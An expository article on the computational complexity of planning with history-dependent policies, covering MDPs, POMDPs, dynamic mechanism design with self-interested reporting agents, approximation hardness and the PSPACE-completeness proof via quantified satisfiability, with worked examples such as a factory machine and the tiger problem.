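# The computational complexity of planning with history-dependent policies: partially observed decision processes and dynamic mechanisms

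## Decision processes, mechanisms and the measurement of difficulty

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how to choose a series of actions whose effects depend partly on chance. Many operations researchers, economists and computer scientists who study it start from the Markov decision process, in which a planner watches a system move from state to state and picks an action in every round. Planning becomes much harder when the planner cannot see the state, or has to learn it from somebody with an interest in lying. In both cases the best plan generally depends on the history, the whole record of what has happened so far, and there is probably no efficient method for finding such plans. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require, makes this claim precise.

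### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a horizon $T$, the number of rounds. The planner sees the state and tries to maximize expected total reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains all past information that helps predict the future. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system, because the modeller can add any past event that still matters to the state. Doing so increases the number of states.

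Suppose a factory machine is either good or worn and has two rounds left to operate. Running a good machine earns 10 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. A repair earns nothing and makes the machine good for the next round.

Backward induction solves this problem by starting with the last round, where a repair is pointless, so the planner runs the machine and collects 10 or 4. One round earlier, each action is worth its immediate reward plus the average of those two numbers, weighted by the chance of reaching each state. For example, running a good machine is worth 10 + ½·10 + ½·4 = 17.

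| Situation | Value of running | Value of repairing |
|---|---|---|
| One round left, good | 10 | 0 |
| One round left, worn | 4 | 0 |
| Two rounds left, good | 17 | 10 |
| Two rounds left, worn | 8 | 10 |

So the planner repairs a worn machine when two rounds remain and runs it when one remains. The calculation depends on the round and the state, but not on how the machine became worn. Any two histories that end in the same state in the same round lead to the same row of the table, so the planner can use the same action after both. A policy that uses only the time and the current observation is called memoryless, and an MDP whose rewards add up over the rounds always has an optimal memoryless policy.

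In general, write $v_n(s)$ for the best expected reward obtainable from state $s$ with $n$ rounds left. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, give the recurrence, which goes back to Richard Bellman in the 1950s; without discounting it reads

$$v_n(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v_{n-1}(s')\Big], \qquad v_0(s)=0.$$

Each round requires one sum over next states for every state-action pair, so the whole computation takes about $T\cdot|S|^2\cdot|A|$ multiplications, or 16 for the machine. Doubling the number of states quadruples the work, while doubling the horizon doubles it. Computer scientists call this growth polynomial because it is bounded by a fixed power of the input size, and they treat problems whose work grows this way as tractable.

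### Acting without seeing the state

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the planner never sees the state directly. In the definition that Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, the first state is drawn from a known distribution. In every round, the planner receives an observation whose probability depends on the current state, and then acts. A policy assigns an action, or a distribution over actions, to each possible sequence of past observations and actions.

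Suppose the operator of the machine cannot inspect it and sees only one test part at the start of each round. A good machine spoils the test part one time in ten and a worn machine one time in two. If the operator has just run a machine that was certainly good, the chance that it is now worn is ½ before the test. By Bayes' rule, a spoiled part raises that chance to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05) = 5/6, while a sound part lowers it to 5/14. This probability distribution over hidden states, given the history, is called a belief. With two rounds left and a probability $w$ of wear, running is worth $17 - 9w$ and repairing is worth 10, so the operator should repair when $w$ exceeds 7/9, as it does when a run is followed by a spoiled part.

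If the operator's previous action had been a repair, the machine would certainly be good, and the same spoiled part in the same round would be no reason to repair it. The operator needs the history to tell the two cases apart, because the latest observation is the same in both. Boutilier and colleagues note that a POMDP can be treated as a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs. This makes backward induction correct again, but it is still computationally demanding because the number of reachable beliefs can be vastly larger than the number of states.

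An MDP is a POMDP in which every observation reveals the state. The blind MDP is the opposite extreme: every observation is the same, so a policy is a fixed list of $T$ actions.

### Learning the state from someone else

Economists usually deal with a different kind of hidden information, in which someone knows the state and has their own preferences. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the problem with a company whose research group is developing technology for a product five years away. The company cannot easily observe progress, so it relies on an annual report in which the group describes its progress and staffing needs. The company then sets the group's pay and headcount for the year.

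The company wants to raise pay after good progress and allow hiring only after bad progress. A group that cares only about its pay will then report good progress every year. If the company adds a large bonus for a successful product, the group has a reason to report bad progress when it occurs, because extra staff make success more likely. But the group also has a reason to report bad progress when progress is good, because the company pays for the extra staff.

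The company is the principal, which commits to a rule in advance, and the research group is the agent, which responds to that rule in its own interest. The rule is called a dynamic mechanism and is formally a pair $M = (\pi, p)$. For every history of reports and actions, extended by the current report, $\pi$ gives a distribution over the principal's next action and $p$ gives a payment from agent to principal, which may be negative. The commitment is binding because otherwise the company could use an honest report against the group a year later, and the group would anticipate this.

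A mechanism $M$ is incentive compatible (IC) if the agent cannot increase its expected total utility by misreporting. Formally, $u_A^M \ge u_A^{M,r}$ for every reporting strategy $r$, where $u_A^M$ is the agent's expected total utility from truthful reporting and $u_A^{M,r}$ is its expected total utility from following $r$. Under $r$, the agent may lie in some years and not in others, and each report may depend on everything that has happened so far.

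Individual rationality (IR) means that the agent is willing to participate. Overall IR requires the agent's expected utility from the whole relationship to be at least zero. Dynamic IR requires the expected utility from the current round onward to be at least zero after every history. If the group gains 5 in the first year and expects to lose 2 in the second, overall IR holds but dynamic IR fails, because the group would leave after the first year.

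By the revelation principle, restricting attention to IC mechanisms loses no generality when the agent can freely report any state. Given any mechanism, let $r$ be the agent's best reporting strategy. The principal can announce a new mechanism in which it applies $r$ to the agent's report and then does what the old mechanism would have done. Telling the truth now gives the agent what $r$ gave it before, and any lie amounts to another strategy in the old mechanism, which was no better. Zhang and Conitzer note that the argument can fail when some false reports are impossible or directly reduce the agent's utility, since an agent who bore that loss under the old mechanism avoids it when the principal applies $r$.

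*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) describes Zhang and Conitzer's model as a POMDP for the principal and an MDP for the agent. The principal's observations are the agent's reports, and the reliability of those reports depends on the rule the principal has chosen.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, so researchers restate planning as the question of whether a given process has a policy worth at least a given number $B$.

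P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof, or witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula satisfies every clause. Each clause, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_4$ or $x_7$", has at most three terms. A satisfying assignment is a witness that is easy to check, though it may be hard to find. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP because an algorithm can try every possible witness in turn, reusing the same memory. Researchers widely believe that the three classes differ, and hardness results usually take the form "no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP".

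A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time translation of instances that preserves the answer. If 3SAT reduces to a planning problem, a fast algorithm for planning would also give a fast algorithm for 3SAT. To prove that planning is hard, one must therefore translate a known hard problem into a planning problem, not the reverse. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. PSPACE-hard and PSPACE-complete are defined the same way. These terms describe the worst case, so an NP-hard problem may still have many easy instances.

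In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis placed the planning problems on this scale in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. The MDP is P-complete, which suggests that even massively parallel computers would not speed it up much. The blind MDP is NP-complete, and it is in NP because the list of $T$ actions is a witness. The POMDP is PSPACE-complete.

### Approximate answers

When the exact optimum is too hard to compute, a planner may accept a policy close to it. Closeness can be measured by relative or additive error. Relative error is a fraction of the optimum, so an algorithm with factor 7/8 always finds a policy worth at least 7/8 of the best one. Additive error is an amount of reward, so the policy falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon$. If the optimum is 80, a factor of 7/8 guarantees at least 70 and an additive error of 5 guarantees at least 75. If the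 optimum is 4, the factor still guarantees at least 3.5, but the additive error allows a policy worth 0.

Additive error depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a thousand makes the same additive error a thousand times stricter, which is why Gan and colleagues restrict each round's rewards to between 0 and 1 before discussing $\varepsilon$-optimal policies. Relative error does not change under this scaling, but adding a fixed bonus to every round makes any given approximation factor easier to reach without improving any decision, and ratios are not meaningful when values can be negative. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* contains negative results for POMDPs under both measures.

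Authors also differ on which value goes in the numerator of the ratio. Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, divides the optimal value by the solution's value, so his 8/7 is the same guarantee as 7/8 here.

The number 7/8 comes from MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a 3SAT formula as possible. When every clause has exactly three different variables, setting each variable by a fair coin toss violates a given clause with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor.

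Proofs that a problem is hard to approximate need a gap between the optimal values for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Suppose a reduction turns satisfiable formulas into planning problems with optimum 1 and unsatisfiable formulas into planning problems with optimum at most 7/8. An algorithm with approximation factor 0.9 would then decide 3SAT, because it would find a policy worth at least 0.9 in the first case and at most 0.875 in the second. Ordinary NP-hardness proofs don't supply this gap because, as Trevisan explains, the formulas in the classical construction always have an easily found assignment that violates only one clause. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of the early 1990s made it possible to construct formulas that are either satisfiable or so far from satisfiable that every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Zhang and Conitzer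 carry the 7/8 threshold over to dynamic mechanisms.

Many authors state such results with the term APX-hard. In the lecture notes *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, Demaine, Ma and colleagues (2014) define APX as the class of NP optimisation problems that some polynomial-time algorithm approximates within a constant factor. A problem is APX-hard if every problem in APX reduces to it in a way that preserves good approximations, meaning that for each error $\varepsilon$ allowed in the old problem, there is an error $\delta$ such that solving the new problem within $\delta$ gives a solution to the old one within $\varepsilon$. *Classifying Approximation Algorithms* (2021) lists MAX-3SAT as APX-complete, so an APX-hard problem is at least as hard to approximate as MAX-3SAT. Unless P = NP, there is an error $\varepsilon$ that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve for MAX-3SAT, so none can achieve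 the matching $\delta$ for the APX-hard problem.

APX-hardness thus implies that *some* constant factor is unattainable but does not specify which, whereas "NP-hard to approximate within 7/8 + ε" gives the constant. Neither statement implies that any constant factor is attainable. For example, Independent Set, the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked, is APX-hard even when each point has few links, and Trevisan shows that in general networks no constant factor is attainable unless P = NP.

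Demaine and colleagues require solutions of an NP optimisation problem to have polynomial length, but a history-dependent policy written out in full can be far longer. Results about such policies therefore concern approximating the optimal *value*, which is a single number.

### How the instance is written down

Running time is measured as a function of input length, so the definition of the problem must include how the input is written. Bovy and colleagues follow the usual convention for POMDPs, writing the transition, observation and reward functions as tables of fractions and the horizon in unary, so a horizon of 50 takes 50 symbols. Zhang and Conitzer also take every table as explicit input, with separate valuations and transitions for each round. Under either convention, the number of rounds $T$ is at most the length of the input, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time per round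 takes polynomial time overall.

When the horizon is written in binary, however, backward induction takes exponentially many steps in the length of the input. A horizon of one million takes only 20 binary digits, and each further digit doubles the number of rounds. Balaji and colleagues proved that in this setting even the fully observable MDP is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm works in general. The result answered a question left open since 1987. Part of the difficulty is the length of the numbers, since a value that halves in every round needs exponentially many digits.

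Compressing the model has a similar effect. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot by six features: its location, the tidiness of the laboratory, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. These generate 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, and every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. If the input lists only the features and short rules for how they change, an algorithm that visits every state no longer runs in polynomial time. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) gives the example of a policy that always takes the same action, which becomes exponentially long when written as a table of states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, by Martin Mundhenk and colleagues, reports that for some very compact models the optimal policy provably cannot be computed in polynomial time, whether or not P = NP. POMDPs and dynamic mechanisms are hard even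 without compression, when the input spells out every table in full and the horizon is short.

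## History-dependent policies and the size of a written-out table

A planner who cannot see the state needs the past as evidence about it. A principal who relies on a self-interested agent needs the past to reward or punish the agent's earlier reports, even when the principal knows the current state for certain.

### The past as evidence

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates partial observation with the tiger problem. A player faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely at first. In each round the player can open a door or listen. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever the player opens a door, the game restarts with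 the tiger behind a random door.

Suppose the player listens twice and hears the tiger on the left both times. The chance of two such signals is 0.85² = 0.7225 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15² = 0.0225 if it is on the right. By Bayes' rule, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.7225/0.745, or about 97%. If the player hears it first on the right and then on the left, the signals are equally likely whichever side the tiger is on, so the probability is 50%.

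With one round remaining and a probability $q$ that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth $10q - 100(1-q) = 110q - 100$. Listening is worth −1, so the player should open that door only if $q$ exceeds 0.9.

| Signals so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door | Best last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 85% | −6.5 | listen |
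| left, left | 97% | 6.7 | open the right-hand door |
| right, left | 50% | −45 | listen |

The latest signal is "left" in every row, but the best action differs. In a three-round game, a player who remembers both signals listens twice, then opens a door if the signals agree and listens again if they conflict. This earns 2.72 on average. A player who uses only the latest signal can do no better than listening three times, which loses 3, because opening a door based on one signal loses 6.5 on average.

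Remembering only the most likely state would not be enough either. The tiger is probably on the left after either one or two "left" signals, but opening a door is justified only after the second. Kaelbling and colleagues conclude that, in general, a planner must account for how uncertain it is.

### The past as a basis for reward

In a two-year version of the example with the company and its research group, first-year progress is good or bad with equal probability, and only the group knows which. The company gains 1 if it raises pay after good progress or withholds the raise after bad progress, and otherwise gains nothing. The group values a raise at 1 whatever its progress. In the second year, the state is the same regardless of what happened in the first, and the company can grant extra holiday, which is worth 1 to the group and costs the company nothing. The group cannot pay the company,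 which could otherwise charge 1 for the raise.

The company announces that it will give the group a raise now if the group reports good progress, and extra holiday next year if it reports bad progress. Either report is worth 1 to the group, so the group gains nothing by lying and the mechanism is incentive compatible. The company gains 1 whether progress is good or bad.

If the company may use only the year and the current report, it sees the same state in the second year after either history, so it must grant the holiday with the same probability. The group will therefore choose whichever first-year report is more likely to bring a raise. Truthful reporting is optimal for the group only if both reports bring a raise with the same probability $p$, and the company then gains $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$. Forgetting the first-year report halves the company's gain, even though that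 report contains no information about the second year. Gan and colleagues similarly note that a policy must keep a record of an agent's action to punish it.

As in the company's case, an earlier requirement can restrict what a planner may do now, even when there is no agent and the state is fully visible. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies MDPs with a limit on expected future cost after every history. In the paper's example, a process starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, moves to $s_3$ and ends. At $s_3$ the planner can take a safe action that earns nothing or a costly action that earns 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$ and $s_3$. A planner who remembers the starting state can take the costly action after $s_2$ and the safe one after $s_1$. A planner who sees only $s_3$ must always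 take the safe action and earns nothing.

### Counting the entries

The most direct way to write down a history-dependent policy is a flat representation, a table with one entry for every history. In Zhang and Conitzer's model, a history of $t$ rounds lists a state and an action for each round, so there are $(|S||A|)^t$ of them. A mechanism must specify its choice for every history of up to $T-1$ rounds combined with every possible current report, which requires

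$$|S|\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(|S||A|)^t = |S|\,\frac{(|S||A|)^T-1}{|S||A|-1}$$

entries. With two states and two actions, this comes to 2 entries for the first round, 8 for the second, 32 for the third, and so on.

The input grows far more slowly. For each round, it contains both parties' values for the four state-action pairs and the probabilities of the two next states after each pair. That is 16 numbers per round, and the input also includes two initial probabilities.

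| Rounds | Numbers in the input | Entries in a memoryless policy | Entries in a history-dependent mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 162 | 20 | 699,050 |
| 20 | 322 | 40 | 733,007,751,850 |
| 30 | 482 | 60 | about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ |

Going from 10 rounds to 20 roughly doubles the size of the input but makes the table more than a million times larger. Each entry contains a probability and a payment. At eight bytes per number, the 20-round table would take up about 12 terabytes and the 30-round table about 12 million terabytes.

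The planner can shrink the table by leaving out histories that never occur. A deterministic policy also need not record its own past actions, because they can be reconstructed from the reports. The table then becomes what Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy tree, in which each node holds an action and has one branch for every possible next observation. For 20 rounds and two possible reports, this reduces 733 billion entries to about 2.1 million, but the number still doubles with every extra round.

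The number of policies is much larger than the number of entries in any one of them. If each of $N$ entries can hold any of $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^N$ deterministic policies. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark game with two actions per player, where a player's table for a horizon of four rounds has 85 entries and can be filled in 2⁸⁵ ways, or about 4 × 10²⁵.

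This rules out trying every policy, but it doesn't show that finding the best one is hard. An MDP with two states, two actions and 20 rounds has 2⁴⁰ (over a trillion) deterministic memoryless policies, but backward induction finds the best one with about 160 multiplications.

### When the input already lists the histories

Game theorists often describe a sequential game as a tree, called its extensive form. Each branching point is a decision or a chance event, and each path from the root is a history. The tree for the 20-round example has 4²⁰ complete paths, about 1.1 trillion, whereas the description above uses 322 numbers.

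An algorithm that visits every node of the tree once runs in linear time if the input is the tree, and in exponential time if the input is the Markov description. It does the same work in both cases, but the tree is exponentially larger than the Markov description because it lists every history. As Gan and colleagues point out, an efficient algorithm for game trees therefore does not directly give an efficient algorithm for their Markov model.

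Problems on game trees can still be hard for other reasons. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, note that a player's private information can stay hidden through many moves in a game tree, whereas in their model the whole interaction becomes common knowledge after each round. With long-lasting private information, it is NP-hard, even with two players, to compute an optimal correlated equilibrium, the best scheme in which a coordinator recommends moves that the players are willing to follow.

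### Beliefs as a summary of the past

In a POMDP, the planner can replace the history with a belief without losing anything. If the current belief is $b$, and the planner takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o\mid s')\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)},$$

where $O(o\mid s')$ is the probability of observation $o$ in state $s'$. The sum gives the probability of reaching $s'$ before the planner sees the observation, the factor $O(o\mid s')$ weighs that probability by how well $s'$ explains the observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

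The formula uses the old belief but not the history behind it. The belief also determines the expected reward of each action and the probability of each next observation. If two histories lead to the same belief with the same number of rounds left, any plan for those rounds has the same expected total reward after either history, so the same plan is best for both. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic. Boutilier and colleagues credit this result to Karl Johan Åström, who published it in 1965.

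The summary is sometimes much shorter than the history. In the tiger problem, before the agent opens a door, the belief depends only on how many more signals have pointed left than right. After 20 signals there are 1,048,576 possible sequences but only 21 possible beliefs.

Backward induction then works as in an MDP, with beliefs in place of states. With $n$ rounds left, the value of belief $b$ is

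$$V_n(b) = \max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,o})\Big],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the updated belief. An MDP has finitely many states, however, while a belief is a list of $|S|$ probabilities that can vary continuously, so the planner cannot fill in a table with one row for every belief.

One way around this is to consider only the beliefs that can arise. In the worst case, every history produces a different belief, so there are as many beliefs to consider as histories. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gives this method's running time as $(|O||A|)^T$, where $|O|$ is the number of possible observations. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, call this exponential growth with the horizon the curse of history.

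Another way is to divide the space of beliefs into small cells and treat all beliefs in a cell alike. According to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), covering the space with cells of edge length $\epsilon$ takes $(\sqrt2/\epsilon)^{|S|-1}$ cells. If each cell's edge is a tenth as long as the edge of the whole space, two states require 10 cells and 20 states require 10¹⁹, a growth known as the curse of dimensionality. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) compares MDPs and POMDPs when the horizon and the numbers of states, actions and observations are all at most $K$. Planning in the MDP takes time proportional to $K^4$, while straightforward dynamic programming for the POMDP on a sufficiently fine grid of beliefs takes time exponential in $K$.

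Exact algorithms avoid the grid by storing policy trees. The value of a fixed tree is the average of its values in the different states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The optimal value is the maximum of finitely many such functions. In the tiger problem there are 27 two-round trees, but Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five are optimal for some belief, and the planner can discard the others. They report that most trees are usually redundant, but this is not guaranteed. If no tree were redundant, the planner would have to keep 27 trees for two rounds, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four.

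Pineau and colleagues observe that the curses of history and dimensionality often act independently. A problem with two states and a thousand rounds has far too many histories to list, but its belief is a single number, so a grid over beliefs works well. A problem with a thousand states, three rounds and few actions and observations would need an impossibly large grid, but it has few enough histories to list. Both methods fail only when an instance has many states and many histories.

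Tracking the belief is comparatively easy, since each update takes at most about $|S|^2$ multiplications. Pineau and colleagues reported that robots could easily track beliefs over a million states in real time, while computing exactly optimal policies appeared infeasible beyond a few dozen states. The obstacle was the complexity of the policies, which must specify what to do after every possible future observation.

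In a dynamic mechanism, a belief about the state is not a sufficient summary of the history, because the principal also needs some record of what it has promised. The company's belief in the second year is the same after either report, but it must grant the holiday after one report and refuse it after the other.

### Storing, finding and executing a policy

Over 20 rounds, a mechanism uses only 20 of its 733 billion entries. The principal therefore does not need the table if it can compute the entry for the history that has occurred. A succinct representation is a short program or data structure that does this. The principal can publish a program to commit to it as firmly as to a table.

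The best policy for the tiger problem can be written as a very short program. Kaelbling and colleagues found that when play continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard behind one door two more times than behind the other, then open the door where it was heard less. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required difference rises to five.

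The size of the table does not determine how hard it is to find a good policy or to compute one action on demand, and those two difficulties are also distinct. An MDP's optimal policy would also fill an exponentially large table if written out history by history, but backward induction finds it quickly and the planner executes it by looking up the current state. A blind MDP's policy is a list of $T$ actions that is easy to store and follow, but finding the best list is NP-hard.

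In Gan and Mandal's constrained problems, finding even a nearly optimal policy that depends only on the state is NP-hard, although its table has only one entry per state. If the planner may use the history and exceed the cost limits slightly, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the action of a nearly optimal policy for any given history, because a short numerical target can replace the history.

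For dynamic mechanisms, Zhang and Conitzer note that the table is too large for any polynomial-time algorithm to print in full. Such an algorithm might still produce a succinct representation. To rule this out as well, they prove that the principal's optimal *value* is hard to approximate.

If an efficient algorithm could supply a near-optimal mechanism's action for any history, one could estimate the mechanism's value by running it many times against a simulated truthful agent and averaging the principal's rewards. If the total reward in each run lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 runs give the value with a standard error of at most 0.005. So when even a rough estimate of the optimal value is NP-hard to compute, near-optimal actions must also be hard to compute on demand. Because the simulation uses random numbers, this argument assumes that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve NP-hard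 problems, which most researchers also believe. A short program for a near-optimal mechanism may still exist, but then finding it must be hard, as it is for the blind MDP's list of actions.

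## Why planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete

The planning question for POMDPs is whether some history-dependent policy has value at least a given number $B$. The answer is only "yes" or "no", so the length of a written-out policy can't by itself make the question hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis nevertheless proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this question is PSPACE-complete. The proof must show that the question is in PSPACE, using a method that needs little memory, and that it is PSPACE-hard, using a reduction.

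### Searching the tree of histories with little memory

The possible histories form a tree that branches on observations and actions in turn. A depth-first search of this tree gets the same answer as ordinary backward induction but stores only one path at a time, instead of a value for every history.

For a history $h$, let $w_h(s)$ be the probability that the process produces the observations in $h$ and ends in state $s$ if the planner takes the actions in $h$. Dividing these weights by their sum would give the belief, but the search can skip the division. When the planner takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, the new weights are

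$$w_{hao}(s') = O(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,w_h(s).$$

The best reward still obtainable after $h$, multiplied by the probability of $h$, is

$$W(h)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s w_h(s)R(s,a)+\sum_o W(hao)\Big],$$

where $W=0$ once all $T$ rounds are over. Adding up $W$ over the possible first observations gives the value of the best policy.

To compute $W(h)$, the search tries each action $a$ in turn. For each observation $o$, it computes $W(hao)$ recursively, adds the result to a running total and erases everything else it stored below $h$. After the last observation, it compares the total with the best total from earlier actions and keeps the larger.

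For each round on the current path, the memory holds $|S|$ weights, the current action and observation, the running total and the best total so far. The machine operator from the first section faces two states, two actions and two possible test results, which makes six numbers per round. A 20-round problem therefore requires 120 numbers, although the search goes through 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) complete histories. At a billion histories per second, this would take about 18 minutes. With 30 rounds, the memory holds only 180 numbers, but the search would take more than 36 years.

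The numbers must also stay short. Bovy and colleagues check this for a similar calculation by writing all fractions in the input with a common denominator $C$. Each round then multiplies the denominator by at most $C^2$, so the number of digits grows at most linearly with the number of rounds.

The proof needs the horizon in unary because the search stores one level per round, and with a binary horizon the number of levels could be exponential in the length of the input. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that the exact complexity of the binary case is unknown. It is EXPTIME-hard, because Balaji and colleagues' result for MDPs also applies here. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the problem is undecidable for an infinite horizon.

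### Turning a quantified formula into a planning problem

The hardness proof starts from quantified satisfiability (QSAT), the standard PSPACE-complete problem. QSAT is the problem of deciding whether a statement such as "there is $x_1$ such that for all $x_2$ there is $x_3$ such that $F$" is true, where $F$ is a list of clauses that must all hold. Variables that follow "there is" are called existential, and those that follow "for all" are called universal. 3SAT has only existential variables, since the problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies a formula.

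*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* describes QSAT as a game in which two players set the variables in order, with player 1 setting the existential ones and player 2 the universal ones. Player 1 wins if the final assignment satisfies every clause. The quantified formula is true exactly when player 1 has a winning strategy, which must include a reply to every possible series of moves by player 2. Such a strategy is a history-dependent policy, since the choice of $x_3$ may depend on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

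Given a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the reduction constructs the following POMDP:

1. The process draws one of the $m$ clauses at random, each with probability $1/m$. The planner does not learn which.
2. The process goes through the variables in order, one per round. The planner's action sets each existential variable to true or false. A fair coin sets each universal variable, and the planner's action in that round has no effect.
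3. The planner observes each value as soon as it is fixed.
4. After the last variable, the planner loses 1 if the drawn clause is unsatisfied, and otherwise loses nothing.

The state has to record the drawn clause, the index of the next variable, the value of the previous variable, and whether any value so far has satisfied the clause. This takes at most $4m(n+1)$ states, or 16,400 for a formula with 40 variables and 100 clauses. The hidden draw keeps the number of states small. If the process checked the whole formula at the end, the state would have to record either the entire assignment, which has 2⁴⁰ possible values in this example, or the full set of satisfied clauses.

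If the formula is true, the planner can follow player 1's winning strategy. Whatever the coins show, the final assignment satisfies every clause, including the drawn one, so the expected loss is zero.

If the formula is false, consider any deterministic policy. Nothing the planner observes depends on the drawn clause, so the policy gives the same replies whichever clause it is, and these replies form a strategy for player 1. Since no strategy wins against every series of moves, at least one sequence of coin tosses leaves some clause unsatisfied. With $k$ universal variables, this sequence comes up with probability $2^{-k}$, and the process has drawn that particular clause with probability $1/m$. The expected loss is therefore at least

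$$\frac{1}{m\,2^k}>0.$$

A randomised policy is a lottery over deterministic ones, so its expected loss is at least that of the best deterministic policy. The formula is therefore true exactly when some policy has zero expected loss, so an algorithm for the planning question with $B=0$ would decide QSAT.

A coin is a much weaker opponent than a player who is trying to win. It can replace player 2 only because the planner must avoid *all* losses, so even one bad sequence in a million counts. As a result, the gap between true and false formulas can be very small. With 20 universal variables and 100 clauses, the best policy for a false formula might lose as little as one hundred-millionth. Brice and colleagues use a gap of this kind to show that computing the value is PSPACE-hard even if an exponentially small additive error is allowed. Proving hardness for larger errors requires a different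 construction.

The difficulty also depends on what the planner is trying to guarantee. *Nonapproximability Results* includes the case in which all rewards are zero or positive and the question is whether some policy earns more than zero. A polynomial-time algorithm can answer this because it only has to find one sequence of actions with some chance of leading to a reward, whereas a planner who must avoid every loss has to prepare for every possible sequence of events.

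### A formula with two variables

The statement "for all $x_1$ there is $x_2$ such that ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or not $x_2$)" is true, because $x_2$ can always be the opposite of $x_1$. In the corresponding POMDP, the process draws one of the two clauses, a coin sets $x_1$, and the planner sees $x_1$ and chooses $x_2$. There are four deterministic rules for choosing $x_2$, and the four middle columns of the table give each rule's loss for each combination of $x_1$ and the drawn clause. Each combination has probability 1/4.

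| Rule for $x_2$ | $x_1$ true, first clause | $x_1$ true, second clause | $x_1$ false, first clause | $x_1$ false, second clause | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Always false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Same as $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Opposite of $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The depth-first search finds the last rule one branch at a time. The history in which $x_1$ is true has weight 1/2, with 1/4 for each clause. Setting $x_2$ to true would leave the second clause unsatisfied and lose 1/4, while setting it to false loses nothing. The search records a loss of zero, erases the branch and moves on to the history in which $x_1$ is false. Setting $x_2$ to true there loses nothing, so the total loss is zero.

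The order of the quantifiers determines what the planner knows when it makes each choice. Reversing them gives "there is $x_2$ such that for all $x_1$", followed by the same two clauses, which is false. In the corresponding POMDP, the planner must choose $x_2$ before the coin sets $x_1$, so it can use only the first two rules in the table and loses 1/4 with either. Choosing $x_2$ at random would not help, since that only averages the two rules.

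In this example the planner needs only the latest observation. But if another coin sets an irrelevant variable $y$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the latest observation is the value of $y$, and a planner who has forgotten $x_1$ again loses 1/4.

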